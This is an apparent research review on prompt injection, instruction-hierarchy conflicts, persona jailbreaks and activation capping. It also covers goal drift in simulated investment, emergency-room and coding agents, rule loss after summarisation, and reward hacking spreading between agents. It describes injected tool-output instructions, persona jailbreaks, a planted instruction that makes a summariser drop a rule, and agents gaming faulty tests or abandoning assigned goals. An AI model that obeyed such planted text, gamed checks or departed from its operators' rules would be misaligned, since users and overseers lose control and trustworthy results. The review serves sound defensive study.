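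Single edits became less reliable in longer runs, especially at later layers. At layer 20, the attack success rate after the edit was 23% in runs of one step and 39% in runs of three or more. At layer 24, the rates were 25% and 84%. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24, or editing at both layers 20 and 22, brought the overall rate back to about 30%. The planted text stays in the agent's record, and attention to the markers around the tool output rose between layers 20 and 24, so the model may have used that text again after the edit. An agent under pressure to drift faces a similar problem, because all the old emails and earlier orders remain available to influence its next step.

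### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Neither group measured goal drift. The closest evidence about internal states comes from cases where the system prompt and the user openly conflict, since an agent that lets users' messages outweigh its assigned goal is following the user over the system prompt.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. A program could check which instruction the model had followed. Without a conflict, every model followed these instructions at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

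A model might follow the system's instruction for reasons unrelated to its source, perhaps because it likes writing plain English. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore put both instructions in the user's message as a comparison:

authority effect = (share following the instruction in the system prompt) − (share following it when both are in the user's message)

Three models showed a positive effect, the largest being +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B. Two showed almost none, including Gemma-3-27B, whose chat format has no separate system role and adds the system text to the user's turn. Moving an instruction into the system prompt made the other three models less likely to follow it, with effects as low as −0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two Llama models almost never followed the system prompt when the user's message also told them to ignore earlier instructions. This did not happen with the three models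 that showed positive effects.

Llama 3.1 8B sided with the user in most conflicts between system and user instructions. A probe on its internal states just before the reply predicted which side would win with 97% balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight. A classifier given only the instructions, their phrasing and which side gave which one reached 80%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the result as a readable signal for settling conflicts that can be overridden at the output. The probe alone doesn't quite support this description, because a state that predicts the user will win need not contain any suppressed support for the system.

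Their steering experiment is better evidence that such support exists. They trained one probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the probes' directions. Adding this average at layer 12 while the model wrote its answer raised the share of answers that followed the system from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 15.6%, so again, reading a state well did not help researchers change behaviour. The figures exclude broken text because it can be miscounted as following the system. In one trial, 27.6% of answers appeared to follow the system, but 98.3% of all the answers were loops of repeated words.

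Each conflict had two versions, depending on which side gave which instruction, and steering had little effect in two of the eight combinations. Probes also transferred badly between kinds of instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on one category, such as formatting, predicted the winner in other categories no better than chance on average. If a single internal ranking of sources settled all these conflicts, the probes should have transferred better.

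In an earlier study, *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tested whether the authority of a system prompt resembles the authority of important people. Zeng gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicts between the system and the user, and social conflicts written entirely inside a user's message, in which a chief executive disagreed with an intern, a scientific journal with a blog, or a majority with a minority. Probes for which side would win had similar directions across the three social conflicts, but the direction for system and user was nearly perpendicular to all of them. As in Kwon's experiments, near-perpendicular directions alone are weak evidence, so the similarity among the social conflicts is more informative.

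This counts against the idea that the model has a single internal scale of authority on which system prompts and confident managers both rank highly. Zeng tried to use the social direction to strengthen the system prompt, but the edit made the model follow instructions more closely whatever their source. That result is only suggestive because it comes from a few trials with a question about the capital of China, and because a random edit had some similar effects.

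Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed, through attention, to the first word of the reply. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of system and user conflicts. In the conflicts between a majority and a minority, the majority's instruction did so in 71%. A follow-up, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, turned this measurement into an edit. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from earlier tokens. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system's, the researchers rescaled the values:

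output = Σ α_t m_t v_t

Here α_t is the attention to token t, v_t is its value, and m_t is 3.5 for tokens in the system's instruction, 0.25 for tokens in the user's, and 1 for all others. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, this weighting raised the share of answers that followed the system's instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Adding a sentence that stressed the system's instruction had left the pattern of heads almost unchanged.

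Zeng and colleagues also used the edit to weaken the effect of social authority. Scaling down the chief executive's instruction and scaling up the intern's reduced the share of answers that followed the chief executive from 42.1% to 14.9%. The two kinds of conflict may therefore both depend on how much each instruction contributes through attention, even if they have separate directions. But all earlier text influences a reply through attention, so this is a poor candidate for a specific shared component. Someone also has to specify which text should take priority, so the edit doesn't show that the model itself encodes the ranking. A cruder version that rescaled whole messages lowered a general-knowledge score from 66.1 to 57.6, because it also weakened the user's question.

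### Why many attacks could meet at one late site

Wen and colleagues found that quite different attacks respond to an edit at the same late site. This does not by itself show that the attacks share a mechanism, because whatever leads a model to comply has to affect the state at the last token before it can affect the next word. Suppose that one email persuades the charity's assistant by imitating the director and another by continuing a long pattern of similar orders. Two-thirds of the way through the network, both may have produced the same state, one that makes the first word of a payment command likely. Overwriting that state would stop both payments, even though the emails persuaded the assistant in different ways.

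Tool choices that involve no attack also appear in late layers. Yu and colleagues could not flip the choice between a weather tool and a calculator before layer 18. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to use a tool or answer in words. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write", which led the model to call a tool, and "discuss", which led it to reply in text. In Qwen3-8B, copying the layer 24 state at the last token from the "write" version into the "discuss" version produced a tool call in every case. In Qwen3-4B, the corresponding layer was 26, two layers from the peak that Wen and colleagues found in the same model.

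The average difference between the two versions gave a direction that also worked outside coding. With its size adjusted for each new task, it started and stopped tool calls for web search, databases and email in every trial. In long customer service runs with 16 to 43 tools, adding it caused a tool call on 70% of the turns where the agent would have written text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of calls. Random edits of the same size caused calls on 0% of those turns and prevented 1.5% of calls.

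A direction for calling tools is part of the agent's normal work, yet it passes most of the tests that would support a shared mechanism for injections. It is compact, it acts late, it transfers between tasks, and random edits do not reproduce its effect. Subtracting it might well stop the charity's assistant from forwarding invoices to a stranger, but it would also stop the assistant from forwarding them when the director asked. This would match the result in the earlier clamp example where every failure rate falls because the assistant can no longer do its job.

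Interventions don't always work best in late layers. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) examined failures caused by small changes to the input. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, patching in clean states worked best in the first eight or so layers, although the signal of failure became clear only in late layers. The best depth also varies for ordinary tool use. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) settled on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, halfway through the model. A late site is therefore a real finding about how these models handle the attacks, but it could be either a mechanism specific to injection or the last stage of any choice.

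An edit could answer the objection by stopping an action when an outsider requests it but not when the user does. Wen and colleagues partly answered the objection by using repeated prompts to rule out a general disturbance. Yu and colleagues came closer by checking that agents still completed ordinary tasks, but theirs were the edits that failed to transfer.

### Two meanings of "role"

Yu and colleagues can read a passage's role from the model's internal states even when the formatting is misleading, while Ye and colleagues found that the model represents text in tool tags as user text if it reads like something a user wrote. These findings seem to contradict each other because the two groups use "role" to mean different things.

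Ye and colleagues define a passage's role by the tag around it, and their role probes read the states over the passage itself. Yu and colleagues instead define the role by what the trusted request authorises the model to do with a command. In their main probe test, both versions of the command were inside a user's message, so the tag could not have helped tell them apart. The difference came from the sentence before the command, and they measured it at the last token before the reply.

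A model could fail the first test and pass the second. Suppose the director pastes a supplier's message into the chat and asks for a summary. The model may represent the supplier's words as coming from a user, which matches their tag, and still represent the task as summarising them. If the message instead arrives in an email under a tool tag, the model may mistake the supplier's words for a user's and still register, just before it acts, that the director wanted only a summary.

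The second kind of role may also be partly a distinction between acting and describing. "Carry this out" and "summarise this" differ much as the "write" and "discuss" requests that Gong and colleagues used do. That would help explain why the role direction could change which tool a model chose yet do little against attacks in Slack.

The probe's high score also doesn't show that it would work against an attacker. The sentences that framed each command were honest, but an attacker can write one that asks the model to carry the command out. A direct comparison would put such a sentence inside a tool result and apply both probes to the same run. If the command's words looked like a user's but the state before the action still marked the command as data, the model would have mistaken who was speaking while keeping the command separate from the user's actual request. Any obedience would then have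 to come from a later step. If both probes gave the wrong answer, the confusion about who was speaking would have spread to the model's understanding of its task.

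## Persona measurements in jailbreaks and long conversations

A change of persona may link goal drift to jailbreaks, because models can move away from their default character both under attack and in ordinary conversation. This makes it a better candidate than refusal or source misjudgement, which don't easily explain goal drift.

### An axis built from 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied this movement in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and leviathans. Each character had five system prompts and answered the same 240 questions, which makes 1,200 answers per character. Another language model checked which answers stayed in character. The researchers averaged the internal states over those answers to get one vector per character, and did the same for the model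 answering as itself. The axis is the difference:

axis = (average state as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played characters)

A subtraction like this always produces some direction, whether or not it is important in the model, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the line along which the character vectors varied most. In all three models, this line ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the default assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. The cosine between this line and the axis found by subtraction was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. However, the main dimensions of difference between characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' states during ordinary chat. The rest probably reflects things like topic and wording.

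### Drift without an attacker

Lu and colleagues tested what moves a model along the axis by having three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Helping with coding and writing mostly kept the models being tested near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models being tested well away from it. In one simulated conversation, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was conscious, but later encouraged the user's delusions, even after the user mentioned that family members were worried.

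The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, which depended much less on its previous position. The measurements therefore only partly fit the gradual slide that the word "drift" suggests. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user writes next.

A model can also move back toward its default persona. In another conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of insider-trading information and answered several unethical questions. After a series of requests for ordinary explanations, its position returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. The charity assistant mostly handles practical requests like these, so it might stay close to its default persona even during the months when it switches to cheaper couriers.

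### Persona jailbreaks and activation capping

Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. The jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers. The models usually responded to the question with a harmless answer, so the effect does not depend on refusing.

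A model's distance from the assistant persona only roughly predicts how often it will give harmful answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the model a character and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. Its distance from the assistant after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

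Constant steering can damage a model's ordinary abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes a state only when it falls below a floor τ on the axis:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5, a state at 3 moves up to 5 and a state at 7 stays where it is. The researchers applied the cap at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A summary by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and the floor τ by comparing many settings on these tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the cap works.

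They then replayed the user messages from the conversations that had gone wrong, with the cap in place. Qwen's replies no longer encouraged the delusions, and Llama's treated a user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The same cap therefore helped against both a deliberate attack and unintended drift. This is the best evidence that the two can share a component, although it covers only conversational drift and jailbreaks that assign the model a character.

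Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found a similar steering effect in Qwen 3 32B with a different persona jailbreak. Across nine languages, steering towards the assistant reduced clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%, while steering away raised it to 58%. They also built a separate axis for each of 31 languages, and the cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 non-English languages, the model's default state was already below the English floor, so the cap would alter even ordinary replies. The cap's apparent lack of harm to normal behaviour may therefore be limited to English.

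### Whether persona acts before or after refusal

If persona jailbreaks work by weakening refusal, persona and refusal should interact somewhere in the model. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a "compliant persona" direction, added it at layer 20 and sent the models 313 harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama.

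| Edits | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Add the compliant direction at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Add it, and add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Add it, and add the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Add it, and add the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Add it, then remove it at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Add it, then remove it at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Add it, then remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

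Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes refusal first, and the persona then controls whether refusal reaches the reply. The effect was smaller in Qwen, where refusals fell from 69% to 32%, but removing the direction at layer 20 or 22 again restored them to about their original level.

The recovery to 96.8% is weak evidence for this order because Zhong and Li added the direction and removed it immediately afterward at the same layer, so the second edit largely cancelled the first. The recovery at layer 22 is more informative because it suggests that most of the direction's effect on refusal happens after that layer. The results for adding refusal may also reflect the order of the edits, since a strong edit at layer 20 could easily override one at layer 14 and be partly overridden by one at layer 22.

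The "persona" in this experiment is also close to compliance itself. Zhong and Li computed the direction by contrasting instructions to give complete, unrestricted answers with instructions to refuse, deflect and withhold information. Its cosine similarity with their version of the Assistant Axis was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so the experiment doesn't show that moving along the Assistant Axis switches off refusal. Losing refusal also didn't always make the model's answers harmful. With the compliant direction added, 42% of Llama's answers counted as harmful, and another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic.

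There is good causal evidence that pushing a model towards compliance late in its processing can block refusal, but much less evidence that persona jailbreaks work this way. Zhong and Li created the compliant state themselves in every edited run. A stronger test would be to run a real persona jailbreak, remove the compliant direction and see whether refusals return. Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack on the same Llama model left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish the order of events.

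### The same attack under different personas

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared three kinds of jailbreak against seven open models in their default state. They then reused the same jailbreaks, changing only the system prompt to give the models one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. The largest increase was against Llama 2 7B, where an attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58%. Personalities could also protect a model. One reduced a different attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. Without a jailbreak, the models answered none of the harmful requests under any personality.

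The increase to 58% came from the conscientious personality. Against the same model, that personality raised a second attack's success rate by four percentage points and had no effect on a third attack. The effects should be more consistent if leaving the default persona simply made a model easier to jailbreak. Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts shared online, using one attack on Llama 2 13B. A performance engineer prompt lowered the success rate by 10 points. A philosophy tutor prompt raised it by 50, although Lu and colleagues found that tutor was among the roles closest to the assistant end in Llama 3.3 70B.

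Park and colleagues then trained a probe on the internal states of Llama 2 13B just before it answered. Across the default state and the five personalities, the average position along the probe's direction correlated with attack success at 0.94. This correlation is based on six points from one model and one attack. With so few points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.99.

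Park and colleagues describe the direction as related to refusal, but it isn't the usual refusal direction. They trained the probe to distinguish successful from failed jailbreaks in the same six states, so one would expect its average score to follow the success rates. On the 15 shared role prompts, which the probe had not seen, the correlation fell to 0.61. That is still evidence that the context a system prompt creates affects jailbreak success through, or at least alongside, a measurable internal state. Park and colleagues make no causal claim and did not measure positions along the Assistant Axis.

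### Persona drift and goal drift

Many jailbreaks don't seem to need a change of character. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns. As the conversation grew longer, a classifier labeled fewer of the model's internal states as harmful. The proposed explanation is that each step looks harmless enough to keep the model in a benign state. That could happen while the model still acts as an ordinary assistant.

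Persona drift, a change in the character a model presents, is also different from goal drift. The charity's assistant could stop choosing low-emission suppliers while staying as polite and professional as before, or it could start talking about its favourite poets and still choose the right courier.

A model's persona seems at least partly separate from what drives its choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction inside a model that influenced which of two tasks it chose when acting as the default assistant. Steering along the same direction also shifted the model's choices under every other persona tested.

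A persona assigned in the system prompt is a closer parallel to an assigned goal, because both are text that must keep influencing the model as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. They attributed the loss of assigned personas to declining attention to the system prompt. The same decline could weaken an assigned goal without moving the model away from its default character.

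### Persona during tool use

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurements in working agents, in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long sessions, mostly of software work, from two coding agents. They gave models the record of a session up to various points, then asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was, and compared the scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler of the same length. For one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real record than after the filler. Typically, a model that would otherwise have said it had no preferences named a favourite.

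Across the full set of sessions, this drift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly as the work went on. Records from unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the cause seems to be agent work in general more than any session's particular history. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the average change was positive in some of the five automated judges' scores and negative in others.

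The agents sounded less like the default assistant, but this did not make them worse at their work. When three models had to continue a session, their tool calls matched the original ones more closely after the session's real record than after a record from an unrelated task. Ding and colleagues attribute this to useful information in the real record. The test did not measure whether the agents kept an assigned goal under pressure.

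Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. The model's internal position on the axis recovered, but its answers did not become more assistant-like. The axis may still play a role, because they steered at only one layer and capping needed several. However, the result means that a change in an agent's manner is not enough to show that the agent has moved along the axis.

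No study appears to have tracked an agent's position on the Assistant Axis while it obeyed a planted instruction or abandoned an assigned goal. The experiment would be fairly simple to run for goal drift, using an open model in Arike and colleagues' portfolio test. If persona jailbreaks and goal drift share a mechanism, the agent should move away from the assistant end before its first off-goal purchase, and do so less in matched runs where it keeps the goal. Capping its position on the axis should also reduce goal drift more than a similar cap on a random direction, without preventing ordinary trades. If agents abandon the goal while their position stays normal, or if the cap stops persona jailbreaks but leaves goal drift unchanged, the two probably have different mechanisms.

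The same experiment with planted instructions might show that a cap makes an agent more willing to do what a stranger's email asks. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. If a cap did have this effect, persona would matter for both jailbreaks and injections, but capping it would make injections more likely to succeed while reducing jailbreaks.

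## Simulated agents that keep or lose their goal over long tasks

Most evidence about goal drift comes from the behaviour of simulated agents, because few researchers have examined a model's internal states during a long task. The main test, an investment fund simulation built by Arike and colleagues, measures how far an agent has moved from its goal. Researchers can also test some explanations of drift by editing the agent's record, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

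### Scoring drift in a simulated fund

Each simulation step covers one quarter of trading. The agent receives new prices and a budget, then uses simulated tools to buy or sell stocks. The stocks fall into two groups, one that suits low emissions and one that suits profit, so buying for one goal means neglecting the other.

Arike and colleagues first ran every agent without pressure, to see how well it pursued its goal when nothing interfered. They then compared this baseline with a run under pressure:

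φ = (money invested in stocks that fit the goal) / (money available to invest)

drift through action = (φ in the baseline) − (φ under pressure), or zero if this is negative

Suppose an agent has $50 million to invest. In the baseline run it puts $40 million into low-emission stocks, so φ is 0.8. Under pressure it puts in only $30 million, so φ is 0.6. The drift score is the difference, 0.2, so an agent that is equally bad at picking stocks in both runs doesn't count as drifting.

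A separate score measures drift through inaction, when an agent fails to sell holdings left over from a temporary goal. It is the share of the final portfolio in the wrong stocks minus the same share in the baseline. An agent that ends with 35% of its portfolio in polluting companies, compared with 5% in the baseline, scores 0.3.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per setting. When the system prompt only stated the goal, action scores after 30 steps of pressure were 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to minimise emissions. A firmer prompt to pursue the stated goal and ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case.

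While designing the test, the researchers noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by describing pension funds that needed better returns. Blunt demands to change course worked less well. If agents drifted because they mistook the messages for orders, the blunt demands should have worked better.

Agents drifted sooner when they had to switch goals. When profit was the temporary goal, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps, even without added pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and showed no drift through action in 240 runs. Scores for drift through inaction were consistently higher than those for drift through action, so the agents were worse at selling old holdings than at making the right new purchases.

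### How the record shapes later steps

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift simply because so much text follows their goal. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift scores were much lower than in the original runs, with one exception, so the amount of text after the goal explains little of the drift by itself.

Drift rose when random strings replaced the agent's earlier steps, but this supports the continuation account less than it seems to. An agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it receives the maximum drift score without having adopted a rival goal. The models most affected by the random strings also tended to drift most in the original test, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

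Pattern-matching explains why agents with a firm prompt resisted pressure so well when they didn't have to switch goals. An agent that buys the right stocks in the first quarter can keep to its goal by repeating its earlier choices. In the switching test, the same habit prevents it from returning to its goal. Repeating past behaviour therefore causes failure only when that behaviour conflicts with the goal.

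Arike and colleagues also had models continue each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet showed drift through action for the first time when it continued a record from GPT-4o mini. Most individual differences were not significant. Large gaps between the two models remained, so an agent's record doesn't fully determine what it does next.

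### Newer models and a weaker model's record

Menon and colleagues repeated this exchange with newer models. The method is called context conditioning, because the agent starts from a record of earlier steps, in this case another model's. They scored only the current state of the portfolio, so that an agent could recover fully:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / (total budget)

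With $70 million in the right stocks and $30 million in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. This formula subtracts no baseline, so ordinary mistakes count as drift.

The agents had to maximise profit while receiving complaints about environmental damage. GPT-4o mini drifted from this goal over 30 steps, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed only small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps under the same kind of pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently.

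The goal-switching version was harder. After a record of 32 steps under the temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models invested each new budget according to the right goal but kept the old stocks, even though the system prompt explicitly required them to use the whole budget.

The continuation account fits this inherited drift better than role confusion does, since the drifting record contains many examples of the wrong behaviour. Role confusion doesn't easily explain the drift because the steps in the record look like the agent's own, and the agent has good reason to trust its own earlier work.

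An agent's record of its own actions can also keep it on an old goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The new goal was at the start of the context, where models most readily recognise system text, so its position is unlikely to explain the failures.

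The effect of taking over another model's record depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while administrators' messages and patients' deaths pushed them to treat the most serious cases first. The drift score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. After taking over a record from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less likely to confuse agents than managing a portfolio with many tools.

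These results come from small samples, with ten random seeds for most of the fund experiments and five for the emergency room. The main conditioning test also used the record of a single GPT-4o mini run, so quirks of that run could have affected every model that continued it. No one appears to have repeated the experiments on the several generations of models released since. The finding that newer models can inherit drift may therefore hold up better than the ranking of particular models.

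### Obeying the system prompt and keeping a goal

If a failure to rank sources caused both prompt injection and goal drift, models that follow the instruction hierarchy should also keep their goals. In Menon and colleagues' test of the hierarchy, the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user asked for low emissions. An agent passed a run if its average drift from the profit goal stayed below 0.2 for ten steps. The table compares the results with those of two drift tests in which the models did not start from another model's record.

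| Model | Follows the system goal over the user's | Returns after a 32-step temporary goal | Adopts a rewritten system goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | In every run | Low drift | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | In every run | Low drift | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Next best | Notable drift | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Rarely | Low drift | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Rarely | Notable drift | No |

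Menon and colleagues consider Claude more resistant to drift than Qwen, but Claude had the same trouble in these two tests. Gemini's resistance is also limited, since it copied the drift in GPT-4o mini's record. The evidence against a close link therefore comes mostly from Qwen and partly from Gemini.

The hierarchy test also lacked a control that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used, in which both instructions come from the user. Without it, a model that is simply biased toward low emissions would appear to ignore the hierarchy. Such a model would also readily adopt a system goal rewritten to favor low emissions, as Gemini did. But this bias alone can't explain Gemini's results, because Gemini kept pursuing the profit goal through 30 steps of environmental pressure.

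Even a model that passes ten runs out of ten could have a true success rate as low as 69%, the lower bound of the usual 95% confidence interval. Both models with perfect scores also came from OpenAI, which may have trained them against each failure separately. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much a correct ranking of sources helps to prevent drift.

### Drift towards the model's own values

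Goal drift does not always lead towards harm. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were more likely to break a rule when breaking it seemed safer. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 12 successive programming requests in a small software project. They put a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and added code comments in favour of the other value. They then swapped the values favoured by the rule and the comments. An automatic check of the code showed which value the agent had followed at each step.

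GPT-5 mini had the clearest result. When its rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, violations rose from zero to 100% of runs by the ninth request. When its rule required raw user data and the comments favoured privacy, it went from never violating the rule without pressure to violating it almost always. With the rules and comments reversed, it almost always kept to security and privacy. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry in two of the three pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy.

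If the model simply obeyed the latest text, it would drift in both directions, so its learned values seem to matter. But it's hard to write equally forceful comments for and against security, so some of the asymmetry may come from the comments. The study also had only ten runs per condition. In Menon and colleagues' emergency room test, most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first even though critical patients could die while waiting. If values always determined which goal a model followed, that test should have produced much more drift.

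The coding test also overlaps with prompt injection. Some comments were mild suggestions from colleagues, but others ordered the agent to stop doing what the system prompt required. An agent that read such an order in a file and obeyed it had followed an indirect injection. Saebo and colleagues mixed both kinds of comment within runs, so their results don't show how much of the drift depended on the orders.

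The direction of this drift is a problem for the shared-mechanism hypothesis. In a jailbreak, pressure from the text overcomes the model's safety training, but here safety training probably helped the text overcome an assigned rule. Strengthening a model's concern for privacy and security might make it harder to jailbreak but more likely to abandon an instruction that appears unsafe. An attacker could exploit that by inventing a security problem.

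### Rules that drop out of the record

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its input. Long records eventually exceed the model's limit or become expensive to process, so the software that runs an agent periodically replaces older steps with a short summary. If the charity's director had given the rule about new suppliers in an early message instead of the system prompt, a summary might list every unpaid invoice but leave out the rule.

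In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after the record of their session is summarised. Each test session began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of ordinary work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. Across nine rules and seven models, no agent broke the rule when it had the full record. After one round of summarising, agents broke it in 30% of sessions, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. In a related test, the violation rate rose to 78% after four rounds.

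Chen tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. Across several kinds of compressed record, agents broke a rule 38% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary kept it. GLM-5.1 always followed the rule when given the full record of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never after the rule was restored to the same summary.

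GLM-5.1's good result in the main test came from its summaries. Chen had three models write summaries for one another, and which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. Agents that received GLM's summaries broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time, but GLM broke them 53% of the time when DeepSeek wrote the summary. A developer who tested only GLM's final actions could easily mistake it for a model that was unusually faithful to its instructions.

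Summarising caused no extra violations of rules in the system message when the software preserved that message. When the same rules came from a user, a memory store or a tool, summarising raised violations by 33 to 50 percentage points. It raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 points, but violations of broader safety norms by only 6, because the models often refused requests that broke those norms even without a written rule.

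Summarising therefore affects assigned rules much more than the safety limits that developers train into a model. If a summary leaves out a spending limit, editing the model's refusal direction cannot restore it, because the model no longer has access to the number. This is still goal drift by the behavioural definition, because the agent gradually stops following an instruction that remains in force.

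The loss of a rule can also begin with a prompt injection. Chen planted text that encouraged the summariser to omit the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored one version completely, but another led to violations in 65% of sessions. The summariser had followed an instruction from an untrusted source, and the agent then broke a rule it could no longer see. One failure caused the other here, but that does not show that they share a mechanism.

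### Cheating that spreads between agents

Records can carry bad behaviour from one agent to another even when every agent can still see the rule against it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems that each contained a faulty test. Correct code always failed the test, and the instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass it. Doing so would be reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the check. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

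In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models tested, cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a file of the code its teammates had submitted. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A single accepted cheat in the record was often enough to make agents cheat much more. In a test of three OpenAI models, adding one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Adding two more had a much smaller effect. Many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, needed far more examples to work consistently. The agents wrote their own code instead of copying the example word for word, so they had picked up a method or an idea of what was allowed.

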